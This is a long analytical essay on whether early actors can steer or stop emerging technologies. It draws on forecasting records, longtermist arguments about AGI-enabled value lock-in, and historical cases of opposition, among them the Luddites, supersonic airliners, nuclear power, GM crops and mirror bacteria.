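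AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes one such search. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of some 20 cases, scoring them on criteria such as how far ahead people acted and how little feedback they had along the way. None was a clear example of successful foresight, though six seemed worth further study, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance. Several famous cases, such as Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded gasoline, turned out to be responses to existing problems. Because the research on each case was so brief and the scores were highly uncertain, the survey doesn't rule out good examples.

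The highest score went to the physicist Leo Szilard. *Examples of early action on risks*, by AI Impacts, recounts how he patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold research that might help Germany build a bomb. But in 1939 he and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt, warning about a German bomb and suggesting that the United States pursue its own. Szilard saw the danger 11 years before Hiroshima, but part of his response was to encourage the development of the technology he feared.

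Foreseeing a technology is also easier than foreseeing the details that matter for steering it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before they existed. His bombs were small and burned indefinitely, making old battlefields uninhabitable, so a government that took him seriously might have prepared for the wrong weapon.

Technology forecasts in general have a better record than the search for successful steering might suggest. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky reports on nonfiction predictions by three science fiction writers about events at least 30 years away. Leaving out ambiguous cases, Isaac Asimov was right 44% of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two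 above the road. Karnofsky called their overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless. A 44% success rate isn't necessarily worse than chance, because a specific prediction can be wrong in many ways. Heinlein, though, was right once and wrong 16 times on his more difficult predictions.

Old forecasts provide little further evidence. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that forecasters often used vague language, rarely gave probabilities, and usually left no simple baseline for comparison. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research provides little evidence about forecasts over decades, because most of its "long-term" forecasts looked only three to five years ahead. People often cite it as evidence that the accuracy of expert predictions declines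 towards chance after five years, but Muehlhauser found that the decline was smaller than he had assumed.

Karnofsky is still optimistic about steering, mainly because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are now visible enough to steer around. He also thinks that today's forecasters are more rigorous and that few people are working on steering. Better forecasts of when AI will arrive would at least help people decide when to act.

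Feedback may matter more than long-range foresight. AI Impacts found that even people who seemed to be preparing blindly usually had something to learn from. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and Swiss military planners could watch other countries' wars. If AI provides similar feedback, people can steer it a few years at a time and correct their mistakes. But if they can't recover from the first serious failure, they have to be right in advance, and the historical record offers little reason to think they will be.

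## Can early influence outlast the technology it shaped?

The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted about 150 years, a short time in human history. Longtermists, who think people should give great weight to the distant future, are interested in influence that could last for millions of years. For them, how long a change lasts can matter more than how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change improves the world by one unit a year, and that each year there is a 1% chance that something undoes it. The change is then worth about 100 units on average. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the same change is worth about a million units.

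If every effect fades within a few centuries, early steering has no lasting value. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill discuss this "washing-out hypothesis" in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). It holds that the expected difference between the effects of two actions shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects tend to matter most. The hypothesis concerns only predictable effects. A delayed train may change who meets whom, and therefore who is alive a thousand years later, but nobody deciding whether to delay it could know if that would be good or bad.

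Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects often fade over time. They make an exception for cases where the world may soon settle into one of several very long-lasting states, because changing the odds of reaching each one has an equally long-lasting effect. Extinction is the standard example, and many people who worry about effects fading treat it as a special case.

### Three conditions

MacAskill argued in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that other events could have effects as lasting as extinction. Such an effect has to meet three conditions:

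1. It could easily have gone otherwise.
2. On average, it will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
3. It predictably changes how good the distant future is likely to be.

Stephenson's railway gauge meets the first condition but fails the third, however long it lasts, because nobody expects wider tracks to make the distant future better or worse.

MacAskill also thinks that extinction is less of a special case than it looks, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Failing that, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one half, there is only a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it seemed, provided the replacements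 would be as good as we are. Anyone who expects them to be worse must judge the quality of the distant future, which sceptics say people can't do.

### How influence could become permanent

In the past, rulers have died, their successors have wanted different things, and their institutions have drifted from their original purpose. MacAskill expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, to make all of this avoidable. He describes several ways it could happen:

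- A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original to check that the working versions haven't changed their goals.
- Leaders could live indefinitely, either because medicine has stopped ageing or as digital copies.
- Whoever designs new beings, most of which would probably be AIs, could choose their preferences. A dictator wouldn't need to watch citizens who were certain never to rebel.
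- People could modify themselves so that no evidence would ever change a particular belief or loyalty.
- A single world power would have no rivals to conquer it or force it to change.

The technical argument is most developed for institutions, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Digital storage can preserve a goal almost perfectly. If each of three copies of a bit has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. The harder problem is that an AI has to keep learning, which might change its values. The institution could reset its systems often, or ask many fresh copies of the original AI to judge a difficult case. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about feasibility, and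 it assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself.

The evidence on immortality is weaker. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging.

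A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls, as the following invented numbers show.

| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 150 years | After about 10,000 years | After about 10 million years |
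|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 21% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| The same periods, but the risk also halves each time | 82% | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, the government has an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. So the early decades matter most, and anyone who wants to prevent permanent rule has a strong reason to act then.

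MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Suppose a good future and a bad one are equally likely. The expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles which one happens and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged. It also falls by a third if the odds are certain to move from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other.

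The figure is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. It also measures how much of the future will be settled, rather than how much any particular person can influence it. If a general seizes the world's most powerful AI, the range of possible futures may shrink greatly, but a charity with ten employees may have had no way to affect the outcome.

### Lock-in without standing still

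For competing products, lock-in usually means that almost everyone keeps using the same one. Finnveden and colleagues define it more broadly. They say a feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

Early influence can last even if nothing stays the same. Rain that falls on one side of a mountain range may run through streams, lakes and rivers for months, but it is already clear which ocean it will reach. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is developed. Either country's system of government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country dominated could still affect how good the distant future is likely to be.

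Other definitions put more weight on permanence. Stafforini and Vandermerwe, quoted in *What is lock-in*, consider a property locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote of features that are almost impossible to change. Whether a feature is that hard to change can depend on who is trying to change it. A dictator who could hold elections tomorrow but never will has locked in the dictatorship for everyone else.

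The broader definition has drawbacks too. It makes lock-in a matter of degree, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that it groups a ruler who rashly imposes a first guess with a society that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind.

### Why expect the changes to stop?

MacAskill argues that decisions made this century could last, even though empires and ideologies have come and gone throughout history. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a period of constant change can end, but it gives no reason to think that ours is about to. MacAskill also claimed earlier that history shows a pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity, which *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog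 Crooked Timber, describes as contentious.

Finnveden and colleagues give the better reply, which is that a world government with loyal AI forces would not face two threats that ended earlier regimes. Other countries defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and many other governments fell to coups by their own armies. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance reaches 50% after about 700 years. But like Bostrom's completion conjecture, this argument doesn't establish when that would happen, which someone deciding whether to act now needs to know.

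In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history. He called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that no one can justifiably expect an action available today to have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. One of his reasons is that small risks add up. If good values become entrenched but have a 1% chance of disappearing every million years, their chance of surviving a billion years is only 0.004%. At that rate, though, they would last about 100 million years on average, which is long enough for almost any purpose. The risk might also fall over time, as in the table.

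Schwitzgebel's doubts about prediction are harder to answer. He imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into being more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses the example to show that people can easily invent such stories and have no good way to choose between them. He still supports planning for the next several hundred years. Early steering might be worthwhile over that period, whether or not its influence is permanent.

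### A ruler or a competition

Hanson reviewed MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* and objected that MacAskill had combined two different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any departure from those values. In the other, nobody rules, but the values best at surviving and spreading gradually become the most common through competition.

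Early influence could last if one power takes over, because its values at that moment could shape everything afterwards. If competition determines the outcome instead, the same values may win wherever people start, so an early push fails MacAskill's first condition. People could still affect the outcome by changing the rules of the competition, but they would have to keep control of those rules.

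Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values, because firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and their values often change greatly. Resetting AIs or replacing them with fresh copies, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, would partly answer this objection, since a city can't restore its founders. Hanson also thought MacAskill's argument needed one AI to leap far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's 2025 essay also describes routes to lasting influence without a single ruler. Two countries might have AIs enforce a permanent treaty, or groups might settle separate star systems that are too difficult to conquer.

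Self-modification could also either preserve early influence or erode it. People who can edit their own preferences may enjoy changing them. But permanent choices accumulate, because nobody reverses them. If 1% of people permanently fix their values each year, 63% will have done so after a century, even if most people in any given year prefer to stay open to change. Competition weakens this effect. If the open group would grow by 2% a year before losing that 1%, and the fixed group grows only when people join it, the fixed group's share levels off at about half. So self-modification is most likely to make values permanent when the people who use it already hold secure power.

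### Whose values?

Making values permanent would be bad if they were the wrong ones. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* asks how a small group with the power to steer the future could use it without tragic results. It dismisses even an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future as unrealistic. MacAskill, who largely shares this worry, suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up with different views, which would end if parents and governments could choose those views in advance.

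The alternative in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collection that includes the essay, is "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a very good future without having already decided what that future is. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The agreements that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, were explicitly temporary, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the network. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later, and the agreements took effect four years after that.

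Keeping humanity's options open also requires some lasting enforcement, because somebody has to stop others from eliminating those options. Hanson considers this dangerous because a central power strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He thinks such a power would make values converge much faster than competition would.

### Restraint can last too

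None of this favours steering over resisting, because persistence changes the comparison only if one effect lasts longer than the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that early steering improves the world by three units a year and the same effort spent on early restraint improves it by two. If both effects last 100 years, the totals are 300 and 200. If both last a million years, the totals are 3 million and 2 million. Steering is one and a half times as good in both cases.

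Temporary restraint can have a permanent effect. If a five-year delay gives governments time to agree on how to share control of superintelligence, the agreement may outlast the delay.

MacAskill's list of actions, which he describes as unvetted and possibly harmful in some cases, includes both steering and keeping options open. He suggests steering through better governance of superintelligence projects and AI that cares about doing good as well as following instructions. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) also gives path dependence as one reason to work on the character of AI systems now. MacAskill suggests keeping options open by delaying the settlement of space and slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

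Someone with little power can take few of these actions. One possible exception is proposing a clause in a future space treaty or law that makes any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks a person could propose this without much pushback, presumably because hardly anyone expects such claims soon. The proposal resembles Hanson's sideways pull on the rope, except that the clause is itself a restraint.

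Slowing AI would need much more support. MacAskill notes that the United States and China would each be tempted to speed up while the other held back, and that governments would struggle to police software improvements. But he thinks the leaders of both countries would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because the upheaval could cost them their power. Each country would also probably find out if the other broke an agreement, which makes cooperation easier when they face the choice repeatedly. Limits on new chips or power stations would be easier to check than limits on software, because both are slow to build and hard to hide.

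## Has outright opposition ever stopped or slowed a technology?

Opponents have stopped a few technologies in particular countries and delayed others for decades. Their share of the credit is harder to judge, because many of these technologies were also expensive, unpopular with customers or difficult to build. This history matters because the first premise of the case for steering is that the actor can't stop the technology. If opposition has sometimes worked, people with little power need to know when, and whether anyone like them contributed.

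### The case against inevitability

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputed the idea that the world must follow a set technological path. Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, wrote that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She listed valuable technologies that seemed to have slowed drastically because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries mostly avoid genetically modifying people, for example, though they have no explicit agreement to do so.

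Progress can also stall when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. She also criticised the habit of dismissing delays as worthless because they can't last forever.

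Some of Grace's examples are stronger than others. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. The ban surely slowed research, but there was still no licensed vaccine nearly twenty years after it ended, so the vaccine must also be hard to make. Grace also defines slowing down broadly. Her definition includes moving researchers from riskier kinds of AI to safer ones, which is steering as much as resistance.

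Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected cases more systematically. His list has about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he warned that many needed much further analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken*, published on Verfassungsblog in 2022, gives a sample. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

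Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens. Dangerous new weapons and failed treaties are easier to remember than machines that were never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. A later essay in his series, *No True Scotland*, compares the historical record to the wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They burned down, so people now judge the ancient world by its stone buildings. This is a good reason to think the list is incomplete, but it doesn't show how many of the missing cases involved opposition.

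Many of the cases on the list don't show opposition stopping or slowing a technology. Restraint means that people able to develop or deploy a technology decide to delay it or do without it. Weavers lacked the flying shuttle until 1733 because nobody had thought of it, so its absence wasn't restraint. Critics add that many supposed cases of restraint involved technologies that were uneconomic. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, which could explain the decline on its own.

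The apparent cause also depends on where researchers look. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a database of AI incidents and controversies. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon them, legal concerns to 38, and a lack of resources to only 4. But a system quietly dropped for lack of money is unlikely to appear in such a database. When the researchers asked practitioners, they collected 12 abandoned systems, and the most common reasons related to the development process.

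Maas writes that restraint may not be desirable for AI, and would be harder than in many past cases because AI brings in money at intermediate stages and no single institution controls it. Successful restraint can also do great harm. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner. It estimates that not using them during the COVID-19 pandemic led to 100,000 to 1 million deaths.

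### The Luddites

The most famous opponents of technology mostly failed. From 1811 to 1816, English textile workers who called themselves followers of "Ned Ludd" broke machines in the Midlands, Yorkshire and Lancashire. In the first year they destroyed roughly 1,000 of the about 25,000 knitting frames in the Midlands. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers, made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

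The Midlands knitters objected to how employers used an old machine, the knitting frame, which William Lee had invented in 1589. They complained that employers were using it to make shoddy stockings with cheap, untrained labour. This part of the movement was closer to steering, and it had some brief success, as some employers raised wages in response.

In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted to keep machines out. But between 1806 and 1817 the number of gig mills, which raised the nap of the cloth, reportedly rose from 5 to 72, and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. Luddites attacked power looms in Lancashire, but the number in Britain grew from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later. A few mill owners may have waited a year or two, but the attacks had no lasting effect because the machines saved so much money and so many people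 could buy them.

Farm labourers did better in 1830, when they smashed threshing machines across southern England in the Swing riots. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. Labour there was cheap and plentiful, so a threshing machine saved a farmer little, and even a modest risk of arson could make it a bad investment.

### Supersonic airliners

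President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in 1963. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months, after which 27% of residents said they could never learn to live with eight a day. At the end of 1966 the government chose Boeing to build the airliner. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which later joined forces with environmental groups and with senators who objected to the cost.

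In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding for the American supersonic airliner, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. Three senators switching sides would have kept the programme going in the Senate. With margins that small, opposition was very probably decisive, but so were the other arguments that moved a few votes. Boeing had abandoned its original swing-wing design in 1968 because it was too heavy, and by the time of the vote the government had spent roughly $1 billion without getting a prototype.

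Europe is a good comparison because Britain and France went ahead with Concorde. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 of the planes, but only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned a lot of fuel, which became much more expensive after 1973. The last one retired in 2003. So the American campaign stopped a programme that would probably have failed commercially a few years later, as Concorde did.

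The opponents' other victory, the FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States, probably mattered more. It took away many of the routes that could have made such planes profitable, so weak demand was partly a result of opposition. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it. The campaign's most durable success therefore counts as steering by the usual definitions, because the ban restricted where people could use the technology but left them free to build it.

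### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. After 1978 they ordered none for about 30 years, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders had already stopped before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the collapse.

Slower growth in demand explains much of this. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to around 3%, at which doubling takes more than twenty years. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which few people were protesting.

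But opposition can itself raise the cost of a nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 12% to build a reactor, and that hearings and lawsuits then keep the finished plant idle for three years. Interest adds about $400 million. An accountant would record this as a cost overrun, although opponents caused it. Regulators also ordered design changes for good safety reasons, and builders made plenty of mistakes, so nobody can divide the overruns precisely among these causes.

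The clearest evidence comes from finished nuclear plants that never operated commercially. Austria built a reactor at Zwentendorf but never switched it on after 50.5% voted against it in a November 1978 referendum. On Long Island, the Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion. Suffolk County refused in 1983 to help plan an evacuation, and the owner agreed in 1989 to sell the plant to New York State for $1. Construction costs can't explain either decision, because the money had already been spent.

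AI Impacts also lists the cancellation of a Californian nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, Italy's referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors. It describes local opposition growing into national movements, helped by accidents that served as warnings. It estimates that the countries that rejected nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, presumably because they burned more fossil fuel.

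France had protests too, but in 1974 its government began a huge reactor-building programme, and by 1990 reactors supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. France had little coal or oil, and its single state-owned utility didn't have to persuade dozens of counties. Opposition stopped nuclear power in Austria and Italy, caused some delay and extra cost in the United States, and had very little effect in France.

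### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified food found buyers in Europe at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée labelled as genetically modified. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind, and they sold about 1.8 million cans. But the mad cow disease crisis, which also began in 1996, damaged trust in food regulators, and campaigners began to protest against shipments of American soybeans. By 1999 supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own products, and the purée was no longer on sale.

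The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 and largely won, but cultivation in the EU changed little. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and 17 quickly did so nationwide. In 2019 EU farmers grew about 112,000 hectares of modified crops, almost all of it insect-resistant maize in Spain. That was 0.06% of the world total of about 190 million hectares.

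Economics explains part of the gap. The maize protects against a pest that does much more damage in Spain than in northern Europe, so many northern farmers would have gained little from it. But Spanish farmers planted it, which suggests that others with the same pest would have too if their governments had let them. BASF's response in 2012 is direct evidence that opposition had an effect. Citing a lack of acceptance in Europe, the company moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stopped developing crops solely for Europe.

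Opposition nearly stopped genetically modified crops within Europe, and the technology moved elsewhere. European livestock still eat millions of tonnes of imported modified soy every year. The restrictions may also be easing for newer methods. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, some 27 years after the approvals stopped.

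### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally limit bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They urged that nobody create these bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells, so the warning changed some plans immediately.

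Nobody has made one since. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND in November, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. The main official response so far has come from the United States. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a White House policy bars federal funding for mirror-life research, and institutions that break the rules can lose new federal life-science grants for up to five years. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, states that research whose risks clearly exceed its benefits should not go ahead "domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

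The policy is narrower than that wording suggests. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that it covers only federally supported research and leaves private funding for an interagency group to explore. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and 虎嗅网 describes scientists as divided over it. The policy also carries out an executive order on research that makes ordinary pathogens more dangerous, the subject of a much older dispute that the COVID-19 pandemic had intensified. The scientists' warning may have got mirror life onto the list, but there was already political demand for a list.

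So far, only technical difficulty has prevented mirror bacteria, and nobody will know whether the opposition works until someone could make them. Its prospects are better than usual because restraint gives up little, since chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules without a living cell, including some that may become drugs. But the same research could also lead to a mirror cell. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving harder than one might think, even though nearly everyone agrees on the aim. If the tools become cheap, a single laboratory could make mirror bacteria even if all the others refrained.

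### When competition makes refusal expensive

Opposition may have got as far as it did because none of these five technologies was a weapon. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe asked when it makes sense to think of technology as shaping societies more than they shape it. His answer depends on competition. A society that adopts a technology with large military or economic advantages can grow at the expense of societies that refuse it. The others then copy it, lose influence or get conquered. As with evolution, no one has to intend the outcome. Dafoe called this "military–economic adaptationism".

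Refusing a technology weakens a country slowly when the technology offers only a small advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal lowers a country's growth from 3% to 2% a year. After ten years its economy is 9% smaller than it would have been, which a peaceful country may accept. After 50 years it is 39% smaller, which is dangerous if the country has a hostile neighbour. Refusing a weapon that decides wars can put a country in similar danger within months.

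Dafoe thought that people have a lot of freedom over details and over short periods, while competition does more to determine the broad outcome over centuries. Both sides in the argument about inevitability can therefore be right, but at different scales. Austria, for example, could refuse nuclear power for itself but couldn't stop other countries from adopting it.

There is some evidence that rivalry between countries makes it harder to hold a technology back. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* found that, over about 200 years, countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread among more rivals. They argue that leaders promote new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. Japan's history fits this argument. Maas counts the Tokugawa government's restrictions on firearms, which lasted about 250 years, as a case of restraint.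 For most of that time, Japan was at peace and had few contacts with foreign powers. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, its rulers were buying modern guns.

Countries sometimes give up weapons despite competition from rivals. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could take this risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Likewise, many of the governments that gave up nuclear programmes had an ally's protection, or faced pressure from one. In both cases, the governments had another way to get the security the weapon would have provided.

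### What the successes share

Opposition did best when few organisations could make the technology, when outsiders could see the facilities, when people had a good substitute, and when opponents acted before the industry was large. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from a handful of cases and patterns are easy to find after the fact. A fairer test is whether opposition can fail even with all these advantages.

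In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take control of dangerous atomic research and production, and the United States would then give up its own bombs. At the time, no other country had any, making them took enormous factories, and Hiroshima was less than a year in the past. The Soviet Union refused to support the plan that December and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

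| Case | Few producers | Visible facilities | Good substitute | Early action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | No | Yes | No | No | Brief local delays |
| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Yes, ordinary jets | Yes | Stopped, but Europe built one |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | In most countries | Seldom | Stopped in a few countries |
| Modified crops in Europe | Yes, for seed | Partly | Yes, ordinary crops | Yes | Mostly stopped, but spread elsewhere |
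| Mirror bacteria | None yet | No | For many uses | Yes | Not yet known |
| Atomic bombs (Baruch Plan) | Yes | Yes, if inspectors get in | No | Yes | Failed |

The bomb had three of the four features but lacked the fourth, a substitute. Stalin believed nothing else could match an American bomb, and Dafoe's mechanism should be strongest in that situation. The other three features also helped less than they seem to. A large factory is visible only to people who can get near it, and the Soviet Union was not going to let foreign inspectors travel freely.

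Having a single producer may even have made agreement harder. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working, and their knowledge for good. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The review also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who see the years just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. So acting early created opportunities, but it couldn't make up for the lack of trust.

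Substitutes therefore look like the most important item on the list, if they include other ways to be safe as well as other products. They make refusal easier for everyone, including the people opponents can't reach. This is useful for someone with little power to know before starting a campaign. Shurcliff needed a few more votes in Congress to stop an airliner that travellers could easily do without, but Congress could not have kept Stalin from wanting a bomb.

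### Do radical opponents help moderate ones?

Even a campaign that fails to stop a technology may make more modest demands more or less likely to succeed. If a movement has a more extreme group that wants to shut an industry down, which sociologists call a "radical flank", those who want to regulate the industry may look reasonable by comparison. Or the public may decide that the whole movement is extreme.

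Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). In the first, about 1,100 people read about two animal rights groups, one after the other. The researchers varied the first group's goal and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocated violence. The second group was moderate, and everyone read the same description of it.

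Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the first group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it was peaceful. In the second experiment, on climate activism, support rose similarly, from 69.3 to 73.2 on a longer scale. People also said they were more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. Both gains in support are real but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary.

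Radical goals had no clear effect on support for the moderates. This matters for anyone who opposes a technology outright, because a ban is a radical goal, even when people pursue it with moderate tactics. In the first experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 4.90 to 5.32 when the radical group had a moderate goal, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when it wanted to end all use of animals. The difference between these two gains could be chance.

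The design favoured a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison. Participants also didn't hear from an industry lobbyist arguing that the two groups were the same. The experiments measured opinions, and an effect of a seventh of a standard deviation may not change any votes in a legislature.

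Later work is mostly consistent with this. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read made-up newspaper articles about protests. Among 485 participants who read about a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. Only one of these experiments concerned opposition to a technology. Its 455 participants read about an American campaign against fracking, and there a radical flank instead lowered support for the radicals. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, greater awareness of the protesters was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

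However, the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain. A group that only wants the moderates to succeed might accept that loss, but one that needs public support for its own proposed ban probably can't.

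## What happened when insiders tried to steer?

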